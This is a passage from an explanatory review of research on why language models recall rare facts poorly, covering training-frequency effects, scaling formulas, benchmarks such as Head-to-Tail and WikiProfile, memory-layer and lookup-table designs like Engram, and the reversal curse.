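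The formula also suggests that a model can learn more facts if some are removed from its training data. The 410-million-parameter model had learned almost nothing from its 1.28 million biographies. When it was trained on only a quarter of them, each repeated more often, accuracy rose to 23.5 per cent, and with 56 per cent of them it reached 39.8 per cent. At 62.5 per cent, each biography was again too rare, and accuracy fell back to near zero. The model learns nothing about the people who are removed, so this method helps a developer who wants it to store as many facts as possible, but not a user who asks about one of those people.

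Rewriting facts more briefly avoids that sacrifice. Gu and colleagues condensed Wikipedia biographies into short strings giving a name, birth date and occupation, and mixed these in without increasing the biographies' share of the tokens. Condensed text equal to 30 per cent of the original biographies roughly tripled how often each fact appeared, and the model learned 20 times as many facts. One would expect such a large gain from such a modest increase if many facts lay just below their thresholds.

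### How recall develops during training

A model must also learn how to look facts up. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tracked this process in small models trained on invented biographies. At first, the models learned only which values are common, such as which universities appear most often. Their performance then stayed flat for a long time, at the level of an ideal model that has no information about any individual. They began to link people to their details only after this plateau. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data.

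During the plateau, the models were learning which earlier words to attend to. To predict Anya Forger's university, a model has to carry information from her name to the position just before the university. Until its attention layers do this reliably, the correction for a wrong prediction spreads over irrelevant words instead of reaching the name. Zucchet and colleagues tested this by training new models with the attention patterns of a partly trained one. When the patterns came from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau.

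Uneven data has opposite effects on the two stages. When a few people appear very often, the model develops the lookup mechanism sooner and can then use it for everyone. But it takes longer to learn the details of people who appear less often. The researchers got better results by training on a small group first and then on everyone equally. They also point out that the final model does not retain facts it sees before the plateau ends, which would waste some of a rare fact's few exposures. In a general model trained on trillions of tokens, the mechanism probably forms early enough that this loss matters little.

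As soon as the models began to recall the people in their training data, they also gave wrong details for people they had never seen. They were confident in these answers, though less so than in answers about people they had seen. Teaching a trained model about new people quickly damaged what it had stored about the old ones, and mixing in old biographies only partly prevented this. The researchers attribute the damage to changes in the feed-forward layers, since the attention patterns stayed stable. If a fact rarely appears in training, the model has few chances to relearn it after such damage.

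### Early tests on real models

Researchers had found the same decline in models trained on ordinary text before most of these controlled experiments. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, searched 2.1 terabytes of training text and counted the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. They compared these counts with accuracy on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 per cent correctly when the count was around ten, and more than 55 per cent when it was around 10,000.

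The counts are noisy, since only 33 per cent of a hand-checked sample of 300 documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27 per cent contained some relevant information. Even so, the number of documents mentioning both entities predicted accuracy much better than the number mentioning either one alone. For pairs that appeared together in fewer than five documents, neither the number of documents mentioning only the subject nor the number mentioning only the answer predicted accuracy.

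In tests by Kandpal and colleagues, questions about rare entities were harder for models only when they had to answer from memory. To check whether the questions themselves were harder, the researchers looked at human answers in Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The annotators, who had the relevant Wikipedia page in front of them, did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Models showed the same trend when given the right paragraph.

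To test whether relevant documents improve recall, researchers took a sample of TriviaQA questions and removed every document relevant to them from the training text, which shrank it by about 30 per cent. They then trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. It did much worse than a model trained on the full text on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. On questions with few, the two differed little, because the original model had rarely answered them correctly anyway. The experiment therefore establishes that relevant documents matter for common facts, but provides little evidence about how much a handful of documents contributes to recall of a rare one.

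Kandpal and colleagues also extrapolated accuracy to larger models on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. They estimated that on Natural Questions, a BLOOM model would need over 10^18 parameters to match people who can see the source text, though their introduction gives 10^15 as an example. The estimate extends a straight line to a model more than five million times larger than any they tested. The line fits the measured models well, but the estimate mainly shows how slowly accuracy rose with size in that generation of models. They doubted that more web text would help much, because separately collected corpora covered the same facts with similar frequency.

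In *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark of 18,171 questions around the same contrast. They ranked entities by popularity, using measures such as votes on the film site IMDb, and divided each ranking into a head, torso and tail, each with a third of the total popularity. For film and television titles, the head contains 767 entries, the torso 4,113 and the tail more than 7.5 million. The researchers told the models to reply "unsure" when not confident.

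| Model | Group | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Unsure or no answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Head | 40.3 | 23.3 | 36.4 |
| GPT-4 | Torso | 33.4 | 19.7 | 46.9 |
| GPT-4 | Tail | 19.0 | 15.9 | 65.1 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | Head | 16.2 | 30.3 | 53.5 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | Torso | 13.2 | 33.0 | 53.8 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | Tail | 6.1 | 38.6 | 55.3 |

Both models are long out of date, but the results distinguish wrong answers from abstentions, which a plain accuracy score would combine. GPT-4 recalled less about rare entities than about better-known ones, but it also abstained more, so its share of wrong answers fell. Llama 2 also recalled less about rare entities but abstained about as often, so it gave more wrong answers. GPT-4's mistakes included crediting *Choke*, a 1996 novel by Stuart Woods, to Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a better-known novel with the same title.

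### A formula for size and frequency

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combine model size and frequency in a single formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from "health" to "school dropout prevention in rural areas". An automated service compared each reference with bibliographic databases, and a language model judged whether it fitted the topic. A reference's quality score is the product of the two results. The main analysis covers 3,661 references from 16 dense models, meaning models that use all their parameters for every token, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The best fit is

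quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of parameters, which the fitted constant implies is in billions, and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic in the database OpenAlex. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. It produces an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends and steepest in the middle. For three of the topics, the formula predicts:

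| Topic | Works in OpenAlex | Quality, 70 billion parameters | Quality, 700 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 8,504,910 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Malaria prevention | 13,463 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Biometric voter registration | 171 | 0.19 | 0.51 |

Multiplying the number of parameters by ten adds 1.48 inside the brackets. To add the same amount through S, log₁₀ S must rise by 1.48/0.46, or 3.22, so the topic needs about 1,650 times as many works. For a 70-billion-parameter model to do as well on malaria prevention as a model ten times larger, the topic would need 22 million works, more than twice as many as any topic in the study. The factor of 1,650 is uncertain, because shifting each coefficient by one standard error in opposite directions gives values from about 600 to 5,500. A separate fit, based only on whether the model produced the exact title of a real paper, gives a factor of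 10,000.

The apparent clash with Gu and colleagues' finding that a model ten times larger can learn facts roughly 14 times rarer arises because S is the number of works on a topic, not the number of times a model sees a fact. Most new papers on malaria add their own facts and do little to repeat the details of older papers, so mentions of a typical reference grow much more slowly than the topic does. The figure of 1,650 describes how quality varies between topics and doesn't directly measure how often a model must see a fact to learn it.

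Size and topic together explain 60 per cent of the variance in quality, and size alone explains 42 per cent. Smith and colleagues report that the share rises to between 74 and 94 per cent within individual model families. These figures appear to come from fitting each model's average score against its size, with only three to six models per family. Averaging removes the differences between topics, so they aren't comparable with the 60 per cent. The same kind of fit across all 16 models explains 79 per cent.

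The references fit the idea that frequency matters. The papers that Llama 3.1 recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter version and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version, so the larger model recalled less famous papers. The smallest Llama model hardly recalled anything. Eight of its nine references on political science were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years.

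Smith and colleagues explain the formula by treating recall as picking out a signal from interference. A model represents each concept as a direction in a space with many dimensions. It has far more concepts than dimensions, so their directions must overlap, which is called superposition. Looking up one concept therefore also picks up traces of others. Random directions in a space with N dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√N, so a larger model has less interference. More exposures strengthen the signal, and recall succeeds when the signal exceeds the interference.

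They get from this picture to the formula by assuming that signal strength grows as a power of a fact's frequency, the number of usable dimensions as a power of the parameter count, and frequency as a power of the number of works on the topic. They can't test these assumptions separately because their data show only the combined effect. They also chose the S-shaped curve for convenience rather than deriving it. Gu and colleagues also predict that larger models recall rarer facts, but for a different reason. In Gu and colleagues' account, a model that fails to recall a rare fact never stored it, while in this one the model may have stored it too weakly to retrieve, and scores for references can't show which is right.

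The test may also lower scores on the rarest topics. A model asked about health can offer ten famous papers out of millions, but OpenAlex lists only 32 works on school dropout prevention in rural areas, so there are far fewer right answers to find. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model in the study with a known size, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural dropout prevention. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on rural dropout prevention, though the published coefficients give about 33 trillion.

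Matthew Smith, the lead author, co-founded the company that checked the references. The other four authors organised the comparison with human reviewers. Among 301 ratings, the company's service accepted no fabricated references but failed to confirm 17 real ones, each of which contained at least one error.

### Frequency and specificity

Two entities that both appear everywhere will often share a document by chance. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scaling*, therefore predict recall from mutual information, a measure of how much more often two entities appear together than chance would suggest. If P(s) is the share of documents that mention the subject, P(o) the share that mention the answer and P(s,o) the share that mention both, their measure starts from

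I = P(s,o) × log₂ [P(s,o) / (P(s) × P(o))]

The measure is the logarithm of I, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The size-dependent version raises this value to the power 1 + 1/log₂ Φ, where Φ is the number of parameters.

The researchers applied the measure to 21 public models with known training data and to three they trained themselves, with 1.6, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They tested 12,671 facts, each with 20 phrasings and 20 attempts per phrasing. For most models above 1 billion parameters, the measure explained over 70 per cent of the variance in accuracy. For Pythia-12B, an open model, it explained 86 per cent, while simply counting shared documents explained 60 per cent. For the fifth of facts with the fewest shared documents, the measure explained 76 per cent and the count explained 5 per cent.

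One reason recall falls for rare entities is that they often appear in only one context. The Hungarian sports club Csepel SC appears in 398 passages, 172 of which also mention Budapest, and the models' accuracy on its headquarters location averaged 66 per cent. Paris and Europe appear together in 3.8 million passages, but accuracy on "Paris is located in" was only 4 per cent because the models tended to continue with "France". This low score reflects the question more than what the models know.

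The percentages are high partly because Jiang and colleagues grouped facts with similar scores and averaged their accuracy before fitting a line, which removes much of the scatter. For individual facts, the typical error for Pythia-12B was about 27 percentage points. The size term also has very little effect. A fact with a mutual information score of 0.5 gets 0.486 for the smallest model and 0.491 for the largest, which has over 10,000 times as many parameters. The researchers fitted a separate line for each model, so the results don't show that the measure can predict how a model of a new size will perform.

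They also argue that pre-training inherently limits how much factual knowledge a model can retain. At the maximum score of 1, the fitted lines for four large models reach accuracies of only 53 to 63 per cent. But the test marks "France" wrong when the expected answer is Paris, and it includes awkward phrasings such as "[S]'s nativity is". Changing only the phrasing moved one model's accuracy on birthplaces from 19 to 28 per cent. Jiang and colleagues themselves blame the phrasings for some of the failures at high scores. BLOOM, the largest of the four models, also has the lowest accuracy at the maximum score, so a limit on storage is unlikely to be the main cause.

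### What stands in for training frequency

Few of these studies count how often a model saw a fact. Smith and colleagues had no access to their models' training data and used the number of scholarly works instead, while Sun and colleagues used votes or the number of recorded facts. Gu and colleagues used page views for released models, but these measure how many people look something up now. A village in the news can attract many readers although little text mentions it, and a specialist term may appear in thousands of papers that few people read. Such errors usually weaken the measured relationship between frequency and recall, so the true effect of frequency may be stronger than measured.

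Other differences between rare and common entities could exaggerate the effect. Badhe and colleagues note that rare names tend to have more tokens, which the model must combine before it can retrieve a fact. Sources may also state an obscure fact less clearly, for example in a table or a passing remark. The invented biographies avoid most of these problems, because common and rare people have the same kinds of names and appear in the same kinds of sentences. They provide the best evidence that frequency itself matters, while the tests on released models better indicate how large the decline is in practice.

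Even a perfect count of exposures would not measure how much the wording varies. A fact that appears in five documents has at most a few wordings, and may have only one if the text was copied. A model may then store the fact in a form it cannot retrieve when asked a plain question, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with fixed paragraphs.

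## Whether newer training or architecture gets round the limit

Small language models now match much larger, older ones on many reasoning tests. If better training or architecture did the same for obscure facts, developers could improve recall without adding parameters. DeepSeek (2026), a Chinese developer, compared three of its base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The comparison included MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects that rewards reasoning, and SimpleQA Verified, which tests recall of short, often obscure facts.

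| Base model | Parameters | MMLU-Pro (%) | SimpleQA Verified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 68.3 | 30.1 |
| V4.1-Flash | 552 billion, plus 196 billion in lookup tables | 74.1 | 42.3 |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 73.5 | 55.2 |

V4.1-Flash, the newest of the three, does as well as V4-Pro on MMLU-Pro with less than half as many parameters, but it answers far fewer of the factual questions. Three models from one developer are too few to establish a rule, and they also differ in their training data.

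### Facts that reasoning cannot supply

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li of Pine AI (2026; not Allen-Zhu's co-author) looked for the same pattern in models from many developers. The study uses 1,400 questions whose answers a model has to remember because it cannot work them out. A model that reasons well can do arithmetic it has never seen, but it can't deduce when a bridge opened. If any year from 1500 to 2025 is possible, the date takes about nine bits to store, however good the training method.

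GPT-5 wrote 401 of the questions. About 82 per cent of its questions were easy, even when it was prompted for obscure ones, so Li took most of the harder questions from databases. Wikidata was the source of 557, many of them about the founding years of universities, museums and towns. Another 345 ask for a computer scientist's subfield and one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with them. Giving only the subfield earns half a point. The remaining 97 are mostly handwritten.

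Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of obscurity using six reference models, ranging from one with half a billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each question belongs to the tier of the smallest reference model that answered it, and the seventh tier holds questions that none could answer. If a larger reference model failed where a smaller one succeeded, Li treated the question as ambiguous and dropped it, which removed about 15 per cent of the questions. Other filters removed questions whose answers follow from a rule, and questions about researchers with very common names or about machine learning researchers, whom training text covers unusually well. A later automated check flagged 89 more questions, nearly all because a name fitted several people or places, and removing them left 1,311.

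A model's score is the average of its accuracy in the seven tiers. A wrong answer and a refusal both count as zero. Across 93 open models from 19 developers, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the best fit is roughly

accuracy = 0.24 + 0.159 × log₁₀ P

where P is the number of parameters in billions. (The value 0.24 is the one that reproduces the study's published size estimates.) The line predicts 53 per cent for a model with 70 billion parameters and 69 per cent for one with 700 billion. Each doubling in size adds just under five percentage points. Size explains 91 per cent of the variance in accuracy (R² = 0.910).

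For the 41 mixture-of-experts models in the fit, total parameters explain 67 per cent of the variance and active parameters explain 41 per cent. This agrees with the synthetic experiments, in which capacity depended mainly on the total. The gap between the two percentages probably overstates the advantage of total parameters, because most of these models have similar active counts, and a narrow range lowers the share of variance explained. In an earlier version of the study, size predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.49 when based on total counts and 1.69 when based on active counts.

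### Progress at a fixed size

According to an earlier finding, the Densing Law, open models' capability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. If this applied to obscure facts, a new model would match one twice its size from 3.5 months earlier. Li calculated that accuracy at a fixed size should then rise by 0.0129 a month, or about 15 percentage points a year.

To test this, Li fitted accuracy to both size and release date for 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a fixed size, accuracy rose by only 0.0013 a month (95 per cent confidence interval −0.0004 to +0.0033). The gain is not statistically significant and is far below the Densing Law's prediction. Two outside readers reanalysed an earlier version of the data, allowing for differences between developers and between model families. In their analyses, the monthly change never exceeded 0.004 in either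 direction.

This rules out rapid progress but not slow progress. At the top of the confidence interval, a new model would match one twice its size released about 14 months earlier. At the central estimate, the gap would be about three years. Either rate would matter over a decade, but would explain little of how quickly small models have improved at reasoning.

Li says the result falsifies the Densing Law, but the law describes performance on general benchmarks, where Li also finds rapid gains. In scores published by developers, open models of a fixed size gained about 2 percentage points a month on GPQA Diamond (a test of graduate-level science), 0.8 on MMLU-Pro and 0.03 on SimpleQA. The SimpleQA figure comes from only ten models, but it is a useful check because Li had no part in choosing the questions.

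That independence matters because the filtering favours a close fit between accuracy and size. Some of the questions that a small reference model answered and a larger one missed may have been clear, with the larger model just not knowing the answer. Dropping them removes real exceptions to the rule that larger models know more. Li checked the fit by leaving out each model in turn and predicting its size from the others. This tests the regression line but not the choice of questions, which stays the same.

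### Estimating size from answers

Many companies keep their models' parameter counts secret, so Li also used the formula to estimate a model's size from its score. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6 per cent, which corresponds to about 4.7 trillion parameters. The 90 per cent prediction band runs from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, a factor of about 3.2 either way. In the leave-one-out check, 72 per cent of the open models came within a factor of two of their true size and 86 per cent within a factor of three. Estimates above a trillion are less certain than the band suggests because they rest on only two calibration points at that scale.

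Li justifies the method by the storage limit, since a model that can recall a fact must have room for the bits needed to store it. The argument is sound, but on its own it proves very little about size. Answering all 1,400 questions, at nine bits each, would require 12,600 bits, which would fit in 6,300 parameters at 2 bits per parameter. An estimate in the trillions of parameters also assumes that a closed model knows as many other rare facts as an open model with the same score. Anything that changes which facts a model learns, or how readily it gives them, can therefore shift the estimate even if the model's size stays the same.

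Refusals have the largest effect. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6 per cent, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored only 51.1 per cent. The older model refused to answer 15 per cent of fifth-tier questions, compared with 85 per cent for the newer one. Under the formula, the scores correspond to about 1.1 trillion and 50 billion parameters. Li thinks the newer model probably still stores many of the facts it declines to give, though the scores aren't enough to confirm this. Li treats the estimate as a lower bound for models that refuse often.

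Estimates of the same model's size can vary widely. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17.3 percentage points higher when it could write out its reasoning before answering, which the formula converts into a twelvefold difference in estimated size. The average gain across 30 such comparisons was only 2.3 points, but an error of eight points would change an estimate threefold.

Training data also matter. Li compared how often models correctly answered Wikidata questions about an entity with the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it. Models recalled the founding years of journals about 20 percentage points more often than this measure of prominence would predict, and those of towns and other places 31 points less often. Li suggests that bibliographies constantly repeat information about journals, while a town's founding date sits in one section of its article. A developer could raise a model's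 score by training more heavily on such articles, without making the model larger.

Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, could make the small model's score a misleading guide to its size. If those outputs are mostly worked solutions to maths and programming problems, the small model is trained on few rare facts and may have room for many more than it learns, so it would look smaller than it is. If the larger model generates many clear restatements of obscure facts, the small one might learn more of them than is usual for its size and look larger than it is, although it still couldn't exceed its storage limit.

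The scoring rule has caused as much trouble as any of these. The first version of the study, which estimated GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters, subtracted a point for each wrong answer. Contrary to its text, its code then raised any negative tier score to zero. This raised the scores of small models that guess a lot, which made the line relating accuracy to size too shallow. The two outside readers credited in Li's revision stopped raising negative scores to zero and removed 131 questions they considered ambiguous or wrong. Their estimate for GPT-5.5 was about 1.5 trillion, which they offered as evidence that the method was unstable rather than as the true size. Li accepted that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models, and the revision drops the penalty for wrong answers and gives its estimates as ranges.

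The same method has estimated one model's size at 9.7, 1.5 and 4.7 trillion parameters. The finding about progress over time is much more reliable, because it is based on open models whose sizes are known, and it still held after the scoring changed.

### Storage that a model looks up

If storing obscure facts takes more parameters, developers can still try to add them with less extra computation. A larger dense model needs more computation for every token. Mixture-of-experts models limit this increase by using only some of their parameters for each token. Several newer designs limit it further by adding a large store from which the network reads only a few entries at a time.

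*Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) describes an early memory layer in which the network turns its current activations into a query and compares it with a set of stored keys.

Each key has a value attached, and the network adds the values of the best matches to its activations. Comparing the query with every key would be slow, so each key combines two halves. With 1,000 options for each half, there are a million keys, but the network scores only 2,000 halves. Training sets all the keys and values, but each input reads and updates only a handful.

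*Memory Layers at Scale*, a Meta study by Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), expanded memory layers to 128 billion parameters without adding computation. Models with these layers did better than dense models that used more than twice as much computation, with the largest gains on factual tasks. They also did better than mixture-of-experts models with the same computation and number of parameters, which suggests that memory layers get more out of each parameter than experts do. Memory layers may still store no more per parameter than dense networks, since experts held fewer bits per parameter than dense networks in the synthetic experiments.

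### Memories sorted by topic

In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple (2025) instead chose the stored parameters by topic. They divided 3.2 billion web documents into 16 clusters of similar content, split each of these into 16 smaller ones, and so on for four levels. They gave each cluster its own block of parameters. For each question, a small separate model converts the text into a vector, and the system follows the closest cluster at each level. It then attaches the matching blocks to the feed-forward layers of a small main model for the whole answer.

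In one experiment, the main model had 160 million parameters and fetched 18 million more, chosen to suit the topic, from a bank of 4.6 billion. Its average score on seven tests that the researchers class as needing specific knowledge rose from 34.1 to 40.3 per cent, close to the 40.9 per cent of an ordinary model with 410 million parameters. Adding 18 million parameters that were the same for every topic raised the score to only 35.7 per cent, so most of the gain came from choosing parameters to suit the topic. A larger model, with 1.4 billion parameters, took about 5 per cent longer to produce a 40-token answer when it fetched the extra parameters from ordinary computer memory.

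The researchers also asked for the atomic numbers of chemical elements. For the fifth of elements that appear least often in the training text, memories raised the 1.4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 17 to 83 per cent. Pouransari and colleagues explain that only documents on similar topics update a given block, so unrelated text is less likely to overwrite its rare facts. This addresses one cause of poor recall for rare entities. But chemistry is an unusually well-defined topic, and even a rare element probably appears in far more documents than an ordinary village does. A fact about a village also helps only if the question leads to the same cluster as the document it came from.

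The bank stores facts inefficiently if one counts all its parameters. The small model and its bank together have 4.76 billion parameters, nearly twelve times as many as the ordinary model that scored slightly higher. An ordinary model with 1.4 billion parameters reached 49.7 per cent. Several of the seven tests also measure common sense or scientific reasoning, which a bank of facts may not help much, so the comparison is only a rough measure of storage. Still, nothing in it suggests that the bank holds more facts per parameter than an ordinary model. The bank's advantage is that a device such as a phone could keep most of it in slower storage and load only the part it needs.

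### Engram and the names of rare things

Engram, a DeepSeek design described in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), looks up short sequences of tokens in a large table. At each position, it takes the last two and the last three tokens, ignoring differences such as capitalisation. A hash function, a fixed formula that turns any sequence into a row number, then selects the row. Unrelated sequences sometimes get the same row, so Engram uses eight hash functions for each length, which makes two sequences unlikely to share all their rows.

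The network then computes a gate, a number between 0 and 1, from how well the retrieved rows fit its current activations. It multiplies the retrieved information by the gate before adding it, which suppresses rows that don't suit the context. This design partly removes a disadvantage that rare entities have in ordinary models. The Teton Dam still has no row of its own, but the tokens at the end of its name now select a combination of rows that few other names share.

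The row numbers depend only on the text, so a computer can fetch the rows while the network works on earlier layers. Cheng and colleagues kept a table of 100 billion parameters in ordinary memory, outside the graphics processor, and lost at most 2.8 per cent of processing speed. To measure the benefit, they trained three models on the same 262 billion tokens, each using 3.8 billion parameters per token. PopQA and TriviaQA test factual recall, and BBH tests reasoning.

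| Model | Total parameters | Parameters in table | PopQA (%) | TriviaQA (%) | BBH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | 26.7 billion | none | 19.2 | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| With Engram, same total | 26.7 billion | 5.7 billion | 19.4 | 50.7 | 55.9 |
| With larger Engram table | 39.5 billion | 18.5 billion | 21.2 | 51.8 | 57.5 |

When the table replaced some of the experts and the total number of parameters stayed the same, accuracy on PopQA, which has many questions about little-known entities, hardly changed. Reasoning improved much more. Cheng and colleagues suggest that early layers no longer have to assemble familiar names and phrases from their tokens, which leaves more of the network free for other work. Accuracy on PopQA improved noticeably only when the table increased the total number of parameters.

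### More bits, or cheaper parameters

Models recall facts much worse when their Engram tables are switched off. In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) set every entry in the tables of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to zero, and its PopQA accuracy fell from 52.4 to 15.6 per cent. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an Alibaba model with similar tables, it fell from 39.6 to 26.7 per cent. These drops measure how heavily the finished models depend on their tables, but not how much the tables add, because a model trained without one would have stored some of the same facts elsewhere. The equal-sized models in the earlier comparison evidently did so.

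The tables matter most when a question contains a rare name. For "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?", Chen and colleagues measured a gate value of 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". The model correctly answered Anthony Burgess, but it answered Ellen Gilchrist after the researchers compressed the table to about one bit per parameter.

The compressed tables also cannot hold more than 2.13 bits of fact per parameter, because that is their total size. With tables of that size, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still scored 51.5 per cent on PopQA, less than one point below its original score. At 1.06 bits per parameter it scored 48.5 per cent. Nearly everything the tables contribute to this test therefore fits within the roughly 2 bits per parameter that ordinary networks stored in synthetic experiments. The tables may store much less fact than that, because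 the compressed rows also contain information unrelated to PopQA.

At 1.06 bits, accuracy fell by 6.2 points on the quarter of questions about the least-viewed Wikipedia subjects, but by only 1.5 points on the most-viewed quarter. In the Qwen model, the second-least-viewed quarter lost most, but the most-viewed quarter again lost least. Chen and colleagues reduced the damage by keeping a one-bit version of the table on the graphics processors and fetching finer detail from ordinary memory only where it mattered most. Fetching detail for the most frequently used rows worked worse than choosing rows at random, since the most used rows mostly serve common words. Choosing rows by the gate and by their size brought the score within 0.2 points of the original, with an average of 2.1 bits read per parameter. The tables then took up 3.0 gibibytes on each processor instead of 23.6.

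These approaches reduce the resources needed to hold and use parameters, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score on SimpleQA Verified fits that reading. If accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of size between V4-Flash and V4-Pro, a model with 552 billion parameters, V4.1-Flash's size without its tables, should score about 40 per cent, and one with 748 billion, its size with them, about 44. V4.1-Flash scored 42.3. Its training data and several other parts of its design were also new, so the comparison can't isolate the tables' effect. But it recalls about as many obscure facts as its size would predict, while using at most 16 billion backbone parameters per token, compared with V4-Pro's 49 billion.

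## Whether a missed fact is absent or only out of reach

DeepSeek's V4-Pro missed 45 per cent of the questions in SimpleQA Verified. If its parameters don't contain the answers, it needs more parameters or more mentions of those facts in its training text. If its parameters contain some of the answers but a plain question doesn't retrieve them, better training or prompting could recover these without making the model larger.

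### A test that supplies the original context

Calderon and colleagues try to separate the two cases with WikiProfile, a benchmark with ten questions on each of 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money. An automated pipeline writes the questions and discards any whose answer is still unclear after a web search.

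To test encoding, the researchers give the model the article's text up to the words "along with bassist" and let it continue. This lead-in is typically about 100 words long and never contains the answer. Chat models don't always continue a text as its author did, so a second version gives the same lead-in and then asks for the bassist's name. The model responds eight times to each version. The researchers count the fact as encoded if more than half of the model's gradable answers to either version are right.

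Knowing the fact takes more. Without the lead-in, the model has to answer four questions, and more than half of its answers to each must be right. Two of the questions ask for the bassist, in different wordings. The other two run in the opposite direction and ask which band Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again. (The remaining four of the ten questions are multiple-choice versions of these.)

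Each model takes the four questions once with thinking and once without, where thinking means writing out intermediate text before the answer. The encoding test never allows thinking, because a model might then work out the answer from other facts. The results sort every fact into one of five profiles, shown here for three of the 13 models:

| Profile | Encoded | Passes all four questions | Gemini 3 Pro (%) | GPT-5 (%) | Gemma 3 12B (%) |
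|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 23.6 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 7.4 |
| Recall failure | Yes | Never | 10.9 | 12.2 | 32.8 |
| Encoding failure | No | Never | 1.6 | 4.0 | 35.3 |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

GPT-5 had encoded 95 per cent of the facts and Gemini 3 Pro 98 per cent. When answering without thinking, GPT-5 failed to recall 34 per cent of the facts even though it had encoded them, and Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26 per cent. The encoding rates are high partly because the researchers wanted facts that even small models might have stored, so they used facts from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour in their training data.

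In the Gemma 3 family, larger models store more facts and also directly recall a larger share of the facts they store. Encoding failures fall from 85 per cent in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23 per cent in the 27-billion-parameter model. The share of encoded facts that the model directly recalls rises from 6 per cent at 1 billion parameters to 24 at 4 billion, 37 at 12 billion and 47 at 27 billion. Calderon and colleagues conclude from the same family that larger models store more but do not necessarily have better access to what they store, because recall failures rise from 13 to 32 per cent between the smallest and largest models. But recall failures rise mainly because the larger model has more encoded facts that it can fail to recall.

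The researchers used page views to compare rare facts with popular ones. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5 per cent of facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5 per cent from the least-viewed fifth, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6 per cent of the popular ones and 63.3 per cent of the rare ones, a gap of 21 points. This suggests that most of the rare facts it fails to recall are in its parameters.

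The 5-point encoding gap looks small partly because the model had encoded almost every popular fact. Rare facts were eleven times as likely as popular ones to be missing from the model. Among the facts it had encoded, the model was only 2.4 times as likely to fail to recall a rare one as a popular one. For the Gemma 3 models with 12 billion parameters or fewer, the recall gap was not clearly larger than the encoding gap.

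### The reversal curse

Models do worse on WikiProfile's reversed questions than on its direct ones. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) had already found a starker form of this weakness in *The Reversal Curse*. They trained GPT-3 further on facts about invented people, such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, all in the same order. When the description came first in training, the model produced the right name from the description 96.7 per cent of the time, but the right description from the name only 0.1 per cent of the time. When the name came first, it produced the right description from the name 50 per cent of the time and the right name from the description 0 per cent of the time. Given a description, this second model assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one.

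The pattern was similar for real people. GPT-4 could name a parent in 79 per cent of requests about 1,000 celebrities, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When given the parent and allowed ten attempts per pair, it named the child for only 33 per cent of them. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name him as her son.

Showing the model both orders largely removes the problem in controlled experiments, according to *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026). Popular facts naturally appear in both orders because many people write about them. A rare fact may appear in only one, and Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, cite Zipf's law to explain why the problem persists in models trained on trillions of tokens. When they trained models on every text both forwards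 and backwards, leaving names intact, the models became much better at answering reversed questions. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, changed the fine-tuning data in another way and raised a 1-billion-parameter model's success on reversed questions from near zero to 50 per cent.

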